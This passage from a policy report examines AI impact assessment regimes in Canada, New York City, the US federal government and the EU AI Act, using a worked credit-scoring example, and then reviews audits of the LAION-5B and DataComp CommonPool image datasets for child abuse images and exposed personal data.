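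This is a good argument for publishing scores, but not for letting the total alone set the level. The Treasury Board could keep the points but place any system with a "very high" impact on rights, health or income at Level III or higher, whatever its other scores. That would also partly answer the objection, raised in the dispute over scoring human rights, that a good average cannot make up for a violation.

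### Whether departments complete and update it

Compliance was slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that departments had submitted only one assessment and that National Defence had not done a required one. Later, The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* reported 18 published assessments. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 in August 2024.

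For several years nobody could compare these numbers with the systems in use. A Treasury Board official said that the government had no "full and complete list" of its AI, according to a Canadian Press report published by Global News. The first public list appeared in November 2025 and covered over 400 systems at 42 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries and found that 39% of the systems, about 160, were in production.

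The 22 assessments can't fairly be compared with the 160 registered systems. The assessments were counted more than a year earlier, and many of the systems probably don't need one because they predate 2020, belong to an exempt body or have nothing to do with administrative decisions. According to Das and colleagues, 86% of the registered systems are for internal use, but a tool that only officials see, such as the pay assistant, may still influence a decision about a client. Calculating a compliance rate would require a list of the systems in scope, and the register fields that Das and colleagues describe don't include whether the directive applies. The government has promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026, with information on data, training, quality checks and bias. In June 2026 it reported "substantial progress", according to the Government of Canada's *National Action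 Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

Departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire twice, first at the start of design and again just before the system goes into production. They have to publish only the second version, so the public usually sees an assessment after the main choices have been made and are hard to reverse. Some departments publish earlier. The pay assistant was still in design and running on synthetic data when Public Services and Procurement Canada assessed it. The benefits department may have been late, because its earlier form described a model that "has been used" to sort claims, although other passages referred to the future.

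Departments must also review each assessment on a schedule they choose and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The two forms for the benefits model show that at least one department revisited its answers, and the model needed fewer safeguards as a result. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows that several immigration assessments were modified after release, including one for study permit extensions that the immigration department released in November 2025 and modified in March 2026. A modification could be a full reassessment or a corrected link, so these dates are weak evidence of regular review.

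There is little independent research on the quality of the answers. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which 38 students, working in teams, completed one of three forms, including Canada's, for an imagined generative AI system. The exercise changed how some of them saw the risks, but they doubted that the forms could foresee or prevent much harm. Students assessing an imaginary system have no deadline and no manager who wants it approved, so the study is better evidence about the questions than about how officials answer them.

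In the later benefits assessment, the department used the same passage about reducing the backlog to answer six questions, including why the model would have little effect on people's rights and on their equality, dignity and privacy. A shorter backlog is a benefit, but it doesn't show that nobody's rights are at stake. The department also said both that the system exchanged data with other IT systems, which added four risk points, and that it had no connection to any other system, which added a mitigation point. Correcting either answer would leave the model at Level I, but the contradiction suggests that nobody checked the form carefully before publication.

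Peer review could catch such errors. According to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, checked the department's AIA questionnaire as well as the quality of the system. The reviewers came from another part of the same government, which the directive permits. A Level I system like the benefits model gets no such review, so an error that wrongly puts a system in Level I also exempts the system from the check most likely to find the error.

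### Two other mandates: New York City and the US government

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these documents at 391 employers for a 2024 study, "Null Compliance", and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law applies only where a tool replaces or substantially assists human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is ignoring the law or has no tool that the law covers.

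The State Comptroller, New York State's auditor, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city department in charge had received only two complaints in about two years, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it checked, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

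US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires an impact assessment, testing before deployment, continuing monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Canadian test is broader because it also covers systems that only support a decision. US agencies had until April 2026 to document that existing systems complied, and were supposed to stop using those that did not. Their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

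The early record has at least one serious gap. *Wired* reported in January 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app for immigration agents, as both high-impact and already deployed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the agencies using the app, said it had not yet identified the app's potential effects through an impact assessment. The April deadline had not passed, so the agency was not necessarily in breach, but agents were already scanning people's faces. This case doesn't show how many federal agencies met the deadline. Outsiders will find compliance harder to check than in Canada, because the memorandum requires agencies to publish inventories and summaries of waivers but not the assessments themselves.

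Under all three mandates, the organisation that wants to use a system is also the first to judge whether the rules apply to it. A regulator that waits for complaints will rarely discover a wrong judgement, since the people affected often don't know the system exists. Canada could reduce the problem with little effort by adding a column to its register that says whether each system needs an AIA, with a link to the form or the reason for the exemption.

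## The EU AI Act: duties from training data to market surveillance

The AI Act is a European Union regulation that bans some uses of AI, attaches duties to others it classes as high-risk, and imposes no duties on most of the rest. It came into force on 1 August 2024. It is binding, unlike HUDERIA, and covers private companies as well as public bodies, unlike the Canadian directive. It divides assessment between the provider and the deployer, who write separate documents at different times.

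Most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, public benefits and credit, start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

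Suppose a software company trains a credit-scoring tool on 500,000 past bank loans, most of them to salaried employees in Germany. The tool estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. A consumer lender on the Spanish coast buys it and refuses anyone who scores below a threshold. Three in ten of the lender's applicants work in tourism and earn nearly all their income between April and October. From December 2027, these would be the main duties:

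| Duty | Who acts | What they write down | Who sees it | What prompts an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (Article 6) | Provider | Reasons for any claim that a listed system is not high-risk | Authorities on request; the public sees a short database entry | The Act sets no review date |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Risks, safeguards, tests, residual risk | Authorities on request | Regular review and monitoring data |
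| Data governance (Article 10) | Provider | Origin and preparation of the data, gaps, checks for bias | Authorities on request | Changes to the data or the system |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers | People affected, risks, human oversight, complaints | The market surveillance authority | The deployer considers that something has changed |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider, partly with deployers' data | A monitoring plan and the results | Authorities on request | Continuous |
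| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Provider, after an alert from the deployer if the deployer finds the incident | What happened, the cause, the correction | The market surveillance authority, which informs rights bodies | Each incident |

A *market surveillance authority* is a national body that checks products on the market and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. For regulated lenders it is normally the national financial supervisor.

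### Classification and the filter

The provider must first decide whether its tool is an AI system. Lenders have scored applicants for decades with logistic regression, a statistical formula that gives each fact about a person a fixed weight and converts the total into a probability. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some long-established uses of this method from the definition of AI, but it is unclear how far the exclusion goes. In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interview study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, a provider of employment software said the definition pushes companies towards regression tools that can be "just as problematic". The Canadian directive avoids this difficulty because it also covers hand-written rules.

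If the tool is an AI system, it falls under Annex III because of its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use. Annex III excludes tools for detecting financial fraud, although an applicant can also be denied the loan if a fraud tool wrongly flags her.

Article 6(3) contains a further exemption, often called the filter, for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. A system qualifies if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, such as their behaviour, health or finances. A credit score is such a prediction, so the provider of a tool that produces one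 can't use the filter for the whole tool.

A credit-scoring company might still try to claim the exemption for preparatory work for part of the process. Suppose it also sells a program that sorts the payments on a bank statement into categories such as rent, wages and gambling, and calls this preparatory work. If the program mistook a waiter's tips for gambling winnings, his score would fall because of a mistake by software that wasn't subject to the high-risk duties.

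A provider that relies on the filter classifies its own system. It must record its reasons for the classification before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, most of which will be public. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the Omnibus kept it and shortened the entry, which no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons or name the countries where the system is on the market. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but a consumer group that suspects a wrong classification will have less information.

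### Risk management and training data

Under Article 9, which the Omnibus did not change, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life cycle. It must identify and estimate known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt safeguards, and test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. It must consider both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, such as a landlord using the credit score to choose tenants. The provider must judge the residual risk to be acceptable, but the Act doesn't say how much risk is acceptable.

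Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. The company could warn lenders that its tool is less accurate for people with irregular incomes. It could do little about a lender that gives two employees 900 refusals a week to review, so the company's file would probably omit that risk.

The Act doesn't require an outside body to examine the risk file before a company sells a credit-scoring tool. The company checks its own compliance and keeps the documentation for ten years. The lender receives instructions that must describe the tool's accuracy and limitations, but the Act doesn't entitle the lender to the risk file.

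Article 10 sets requirements for the data used in training and testing. The provider must record where the data came from, why they were originally collected, how it prepared them and what it assumes they measure. It must also look for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting in which the provider intends the system to be used.

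The 500,000 credit records show whether borrowers repaid, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If German banks refused most seasonal workers, the few in the data probably had unusually good finances. The provider could collect more records and still know little about those who were refused.

The figures also depend on who is in the test. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 3% of salaried people who would repay and 12% of seasonal workers who would. If seasonal workers make up 1% of the creditworthy people in the provider's test data and 30% of those who apply to the Spanish lender, the overall rates of wrongful rejection are:

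provider's test: 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 12% ≈ 3.1%

Spanish lender: 0.70 × 3% + 0.30 × 12% = 5.7%

The provider could report 3.1% in good faith. Whether its data were "sufficiently representative" would depend on the purpose it had stated. If it had described the tool as suitable for employees with regular salaries, the data might well satisfy Article 10, and the lender would be at fault for using the tool on other people. If it had written "consumer credit in the EU", the data would look inadequate.

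Checking for some biases requires sensitive data, which EU data protection law normally forbids companies to process. For example, a provider can't easily find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to it. The Act allows an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The Omnibus moved this exception from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. A company can use the exception only if other data, including artificial data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The exception already applies, so both the software company and the lender could start testing now.

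### The lender's fundamental rights impact assessment

Before the lender first uses the tool, Article 27 requires it to describe how and how often it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected (many of its applicants are waiters and hotel cleaners), what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the tool, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain. The lender must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but it doesn't need the authority's approval and, as a private company, doesn't have to publish anything. The Act doesn't prescribe how to weigh one right against another, so the lender could use HUDERIA for that.

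Article 27 requires this assessment only from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The supermarket chain that ranked job applicants would be exempt, even though hiring is also in Annex III. Under Article 9, the provider would still have to consider risks to fundamental rights, but it might not know how the chain's recruiters use the ranking.

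Where the duty applies, it has weaknesses. The lender must update the assessment if it considers that the facts have changed, so a lender that isn't paying attention has no reason to update it. In similar cases, the lender may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, which could repeat the assumption that borrowers have regular salaries. The Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for breaching deployers' general duties in Article 26, but leaves the penalty for breaching Article 27 to each member state.

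The Omnibus made the assessment easier to write where it overlaps with the data protection impact assessment, a similar document that data protection law often requires. The lender may now refer to that document or copy in the relevant parts. But the data protection assessment may not cover harms such as a family's loss of access to affordable credit, and a busy lender could treat the copied passages as the whole assessment.

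A lender can also become a provider if it uses a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants, because that use turns a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is. Articles 9 and 10 then apply to the lender. The Omnibus requires the chatbot's original provider to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

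### Monitoring and serious incidents

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as people use it. The provider writes a monitoring plan and uses the results in its risk management. Some of the data must come from deployers, who have to follow the provider's monitoring instructions and report back. A regulated lender meets its part of the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial law. Those rules largely address the lender's risk of losing money, so they are better suited to finding bad loans than creditworthy applicants it rejected.

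The lender's records have the same bias. Suppose it approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 280 of those approved fail to repay. Its default rate is 4%, but it has no repayment data on the 3,000 people it refused. A tool that became too strict would appear to improve, because defaults would fall. To detect this, the lender could approve a random sample of applicants just below the threshold. If about 96% of them repaid, the threshold would probably be too high. The lender could also compare refusal rates between groups, which costs less but doesn't show who would have repaid.

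Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the market surveillance authority.

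Incident reporting works best for events that people notice. If most of the seasonal workers came from Moroccan families, the high refusal rate could be indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. But if the lender never compared refusal rates between groups, neither company would become aware of an incident, and the 15-day reporting period would never begin.

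The Omnibus did not amend Article 73, but it changed where some incident reports go. If the same company or group of companies had built both the scoring tool and the general-purpose model it runs on, the provider would normally report to the Commission's AI Office. The national supervisor would still oversee the lender. The AI Office must promptly pass incident reports to an authority in the provider's country, which may not be the country where the lender operates.

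Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents created under the Act. The original Article 77 let them request these documents directly. Under the revised version, they obtain them through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the company for them where necessary. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws, so the effect of this change will vary by country.

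### What applies in December 2026

Articles 9, 10 and 27 don't yet bind the company or the lender. Articles 72 and 73 are outside the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed, and the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But these two articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that would classify the tool as high-risk start in December 2027, so the provider probably has nothing to monitor or report under them before then.

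The high-risk duties won't apply to a private company's tool that was on the market before 2 December 2027, unless its design changes significantly after that date. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, selling one copy is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. If a software company sells its tool to one bank before December 2027, a lender that buys an unchanged copy in 2031 apparently wouldn't have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

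The original Act had the same kind of exemption, with an earlier cut-off. This kind of exemption gives providers a reason to leave old designs as they are, but a credit model needs updating as wages, rents and jobs change. It is unclear whether retraining the same model on newer loans would count as a significant change. A cautious provider might let the model become less accurate rather than risk losing its exemption.

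Applicants have other protection in the meantime. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies heavily on it. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically. These rights help individuals who challenge a score but do less to reveal a pattern across thousands of refusals.

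### Standards, guidelines and templates

The Act's requirements are broad because lawmakers expected technical standards to fill in the detail. A *harmonised standard* is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a small company would find it much easier than working out alone what the Act means by "sufficiently representative".

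The standards are late. The Commission requested them from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Work then sped up, according to the European trade union confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (ETUC, 2026). The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its procedures and responsibilities. The others were still in development, so the software company can use a harmonised standard to organise its compliance work but doesn't yet have one for assessing its loan data. Developers of general-purpose models have a Code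 of Practice, but following it doesn't give them the legal presumption that a harmonised standard does.

The way these bodies work is also in dispute. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the bodies develop the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters here because the experts who decide what counts as adequate data will in effect decide how many seasonal workers a provider has to include, and those workers are unlikely to take part in that decision.

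The Commission's own guidance is also incomplete:

- **Classification.** Guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due by 2 February 2026. A draft was out by May, according to the technology blog Tech Jack Solutions, but it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final version.
- **Rights assessments.** The AI Office was still drafting the questionnaire for Article 27 in December 2025, with FRA's help. The Omnibus allows an automated version and sets no deadline.
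- **Monitoring plans.** The original Act called for a binding template by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for credit scoring begin.
- **Serious incidents.** The Commission published draft guidance and a draft reporting form in September 2025.

### How providers and deployers assess rights now

FRA's study, published on 4 December 2025, gives some idea of how ready organisations are. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers interviewed 11 providers, 10 deployers, five organisations that were both, and 12 experts. The 38 interviews covered systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eighteen members of the public also gave their views in short interviews or focus groups.

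None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and risks to their business, and some tested for bias. Awareness of discrimination had grown since a similar FRA study in 2020, but people often overlooked the rights most relevant to their work. For example, nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Many relied on human oversight to prevent harm, although several acknowledged that a person may simply accept what the software suggests.

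Interviewees also sometimes disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk. One thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another because existing safeguards had removed the risks. The Act recognises neither reason. Some of these answers may have changed since, because the interviews took place before the Commission had issued guidance and some time before the duties applied.

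The sample is too small to show how common these practices are, and it includes no lenders. Banks have long checked statistical models and may do better on accuracy. There is less reason to expect the same on rights, because they developed those checks to prevent losses. The study is strong evidence that some organisations in sensitive fields did not know how to do what Articles 9 and 27 will require. It can't show whether they would have learned faster under a 2026 deadline.

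FRA suggests a basic method that a lender could use without waiting for the official questionnaire. The steps are similar to HUDERIA's. In the last step, the lender decides whether the remaining interference with rights is necessary and proportionate. Every assessment should cover privacy, equality and access to a remedy, along with any other rights that the lender's business affects.

### Does the Act demand too much or protect too little?

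The main argument for delay is that the standards are missing. The EU's lawmakers say in the Omnibus that late standards and late national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. A provider that redesigned its data checks in 2026 might have to redo the work when the official standard appeared. Small companies would suffer most, because they can't spread the cost of lawyers over many products. Uncertainty about the Act's scope adds to the expense. In a 2023 study cited by FRA, done before lawmakers added the filter, the German organisation appliedAI reviewed more than 100 business systems and could not tell whether 40% of them were high-risk.

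Some of the Act's duties also duplicate existing ones. The Spanish lender already answers to a financial supervisor, writes data protection assessments and must follow consumer credit law. Preparing another set of documents could take staff away from reviewing refusals, and those reviews might help applicants more than the documents would.

However, while delay lowers companies' legal bills, it shifts the burden to the people they assess, such as an applicant whom a faulty tool refuses in 2027. FRA argues that clear guidance would be a better way to simplify the Act, and that changes should not reduce the protection of rights. It also wants the filter to be read narrowly and backed by independent oversight, because providers classify their own systems. Some of its interviewees thought the Act would help responsible companies by holding their competitors to the same rules.

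The lawmakers give no figure for the extra burden, and nobody knows how many people the delay will harm, so the burden and the harm can't be compared directly. The late standards are a convincing reason to delay Articles 9 and 10, because providers need to know what test their data must pass. They are a weaker reason to delay Article 27, because a lender can describe its customers and its complaints procedure without a European standard, although it would lack some of the information that providers will have to supply once their own duties begin.

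Late standards are a reason to give the software company more time, but it will have had plenty by 2031, so they do not justify the exemption for older systems. A fixed end date for private systems, like the 2030 date for public authorities, would keep most of the relief for providers and remove their incentive to keep selling an ageing model.

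## Two image datasets: harms that arise before a model exists

Article 10 of the AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for its training data, but many developers of image software use data that somebody else collected. They download datasets of several billion captioned images that software has gathered from the web. Such a dataset can harm people even if nobody trains a model on it. For example, a photograph of a hospital patient may end up on thousands of strangers' computers without the patient's knowledge.

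At this stage, assessors have no product to test and no deployer to question, but they can examine the dataset if its makers have published it. Outside researchers did this with two of the largest public image datasets, LAION-5B in 2023 and DataComp CommonPool in 2025.

### From web pages to a dataset

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released LAION-5B in 2022 so that researchers outside a few large institutions could study big image models. Its unpaid contributors started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and worked in four steps:

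| Step | What LAION did | Harms that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Took image links from pages that Common Crawl had copied | People appear without their consent; some images are illegal |
| Pair | Kept images with alt text, the description a website attaches for people who can't see the image | A caption can link a face to a name, an illness or a religion |
| Filter | Discarded pairs whose caption and image did not match, and tagged likely pornography | The software favours some kinds of image and misses some abuse; people who check its results may see disturbing material |
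| Publish | Released the links, captions and scores for anyone to download | Copies spread beyond LAION's control |

CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how closely a caption fits an image, largely determined the contents of LAION-5B. LAION kept English image-caption pairs that scored above 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. According to the appendix to the paper *LAION-5B*, this left 5.8 billion of more than 50 billion images. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, calculated that raising the threshold by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs. Nobody could have checked the result by eye, because at one second per image, a person working full time would need 781 years.

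The method also skews what the dataset represents. Fewer than 40% of images on the web have alt text, and online shops often write it to rank higher in search results. Buschek and Thorp found 1.6 English captions for every English speaker but only one Swahili caption for every 35 Swahili speakers, although the software that identified the languages made many mistakes. Some of the content is demeaning. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that Google's developers found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor.

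LAION treated a website owner's decision not to block crawlers as consent. But the owner can't consent for everyone in the site's photographs. LAION did not notify those people, and it acknowledged that some of them might not have agreed even to the upload. Children can't give meaningful consent, and PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* reports that Stanford's researchers questioned whether developers should use even harmless photographs of children without consent.

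LAION hired no crowdworkers to sort the images, so it avoided exposing them to disturbing material, a common harm in data work. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya, earning less than $2 an hour, had labelled descriptions of child abuse and torture for OpenAI. Some told the magazine that the job had left them mentally scarred. Automation reduces such exposure but doesn't end it, because somebody still has to look at the images that software flags. Analysts at a child protection charity did that work for LAION-5B.

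### Checking LAION-5B for child abuse images

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online harm. US law forbids most researchers to view such images, so Thiel needed a method that didn't involve looking at them. As Thiel explained to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, it had several steps:

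1. Thiel selected the images that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be pornographic and sent their links to PhotoDNA. This Microsoft service reduces an image to a digital fingerprint, or *hash*, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view the material, checked the matches.
3. Thiel searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones and sent those to PhotoDNA too. In one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 further results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.
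4. Software from Thorn, a child safety organisation, looked for abuse images that were not on any list, and the Canadian centre checked the highest-scoring ones.
5. Thiel compared the hashes already stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

Thiel found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and people who had downloaded the dataset earlier could still have those images. Thiel guessed that there were two to five times as many items as the search found.

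The confirmed items made up about one in 5.8 million entries, so an assessor who looked only at the error rate would have been satisfied. By HUDERIA's criteria, the harm is still severe, because each new copy continues the abuse of a real child and is very hard to recall. The effect on models is less certain. Thiel wrote that the images probably had some influence, but that a generator can also produce such material by combining what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. Deleting only the illegal images would therefore not have made the models safe. The developers who trained on both kinds of legal image share the responsibility.

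LAION had reason to expect the problem. According to 404 Media, its lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that the team had tried to remove illegal images but there was "no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 somebody reported a suspicious caption, and an engineer replied seven months later. LAION had filtered the data with keywords and CLIP, but Thiel thought it could have removed every known abuse image before release by working with a child safety organisation.

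### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and asked users to delete or clean their copies. LAION (2024) later complained that it had heard about the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. The criticism is fair because an earlier private warning would have let LAION act sooner.

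Deleting only the links to abuse images would have let anyone compare the old and new versions of the dataset and obtain a list of those links. LAION therefore removed millions of other links at the same time. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B in two versions, one with about 65 million fewer entries and the other, which also excludes most pornography, with about 176 million fewer. The removed entries include the 2,236 links that matched known or suspected abuse images. LAION also removed links from a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information.

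To find the 2,236 links, LAION used 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, plus 3,114 from Thiel, of which 1,714 matched. The total is a reliable count of exact matches, though many of them probably led to dead pages. It can't rule out altered copies, because an exact hash changes completely if somebody resizes or re-saves an image, or new images, because LAION could match only those already on a list. LAION therefore goes too far when it calls the total an upper bound and says that it refutes higher estimates.

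### Copies and trained models

The withdrawal stopped people from downloading the dataset from LAION but did not affect existing copies. A full copy consists of the table of links and the images a user has downloaded from them, and LAION doesn't know who has one. After the re-release, an employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, asked a user to update or remove what appeared to be the original dataset (yjernite, *Legal issue(s)*). LAION published a safe way to clean old copies by comparing them with the new version, but it can't make anyone use it.

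The withdrawal also did not change any model already trained on the dataset. During training, a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model in response to the images, and deleting an image afterwards leaves those numbers as they were. To remove the image's influence, the developer has to retrain the model without it or try to suppress what the model learned from it, and suppression is difficult to do reliably. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, was already public, and Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of other models from it.

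Stanford recommended that platforms stop distributing such models where feasible unless they had safety measures. Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). That November, a case study from Partnership on AI (2024), a coalition of companies and civil society groups, still described models based on version 1.5 as offenders' most popular tool for generating abuse images in dark-web communities. The dataset had been offline for most of the year when its cleaned version appeared, but by then most of the harm lay in models already trained on it.

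### CommonPool and personal documents

Researchers released DataComp CommonPool in April 2023. It has 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, also from Common Crawl, and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. Its makers took more care over privacy and supplied software that blurs faces by default. By the time *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, users had downloaded it and its smaller subsets about 2.2 million times.

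The auditors, a team of computer scientists and legal scholars, downloaded a random 0.1% sample in April 2025. The sample listed 12.8 million images, but 21.4% of the links no longer worked. They used software to extract text from the images and flag names, card numbers and other identifiers. Because the software often flagged random digits as identity numbers, they inspected the flagged items themselves before counting them.

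They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, but gave no total for these. One photograph showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition. Another 142 items linked a full name to a person's sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Some of these people were celebrities, but one was a high school student who had talked to a news site about attending a queer event.

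Hong and colleagues made a more exact count of résumés and cover letters. A keyword search found 3,770 possible documents, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After discarding illegible and fake ones, they had 805. They then looked for each person online and counted the document only if at least three details, such as job title, city and university, matched a public profile or news report. That left 168. Some listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Since the sample was one thousandth of the dataset, the estimate for the whole is:

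168 × 1,000 = 168,000

The paper's figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which runs to 200,000. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for documents the search missed. The search was mainly in English, and its last step left out people without a public profile, so the true number is probably higher.

To test the face blurring, the auditors ran a second face detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It flagged 1,445 images in which CommonPool's own detector had found no face. The auditors looked at all of them: 854 showed real human faces, 357 showed drawings, and 234 were false alarms. Scaled up, this gives:

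854 ÷ 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images

The confidence interval is 100 to 119 million. The blurring software detected faces in about 25,000 of the same 100,000 images, so it probably caught most faces. Most of those it missed were very small, which makes them harder to recognise. The 52 missed faces that came with a name are more worrying. The same calculation suggests that there are very roughly 7 million such faces in the whole dataset. Even successful blurring does little to protect someone whose name is in the caption, and users can switch it off. Blurring also seems to have little downside for developers, because CommonPool's makers found that models trained on blurred faces performed about as well on their benchmarks.

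### Is information on the web "publicly available"?

Hong and colleagues compared privacy law in the EU, California and Oregon with developers' common defence of scraping, that the information was already public. EU law protects personal data even when anyone can view them, and a developer needs a legal basis for using them. Health data and other sensitive information need a further justification, such as that the person deliberately made them public. A news photograph of a patient doesn't meet that condition if somebody else published it.

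The laws of California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information, but material that people post themselves qualifies only if a company has a reasonable basis for believing that they made it available to the general public. Hong and colleagues argue that nobody who scrapes billions of items can have such a basis, because a crawler can't distinguish an open blog from a post meant for a small group. They also found that about 0.4% of CommonPool, some 50 million items, came from a website that now requires a login. The dataset doesn't show whether the site required one when the crawler visited.

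No court has adopted this argument in the cases the paper discusses, and the paper accepts that some of the material, such as images from news sites, may be exempt. A dataset can fail the test as a whole even if many of its items pass. But to rely on the exemption for particular items, a company would have to know what they were and where they came from, and developers who scrape at this scale usually don't.

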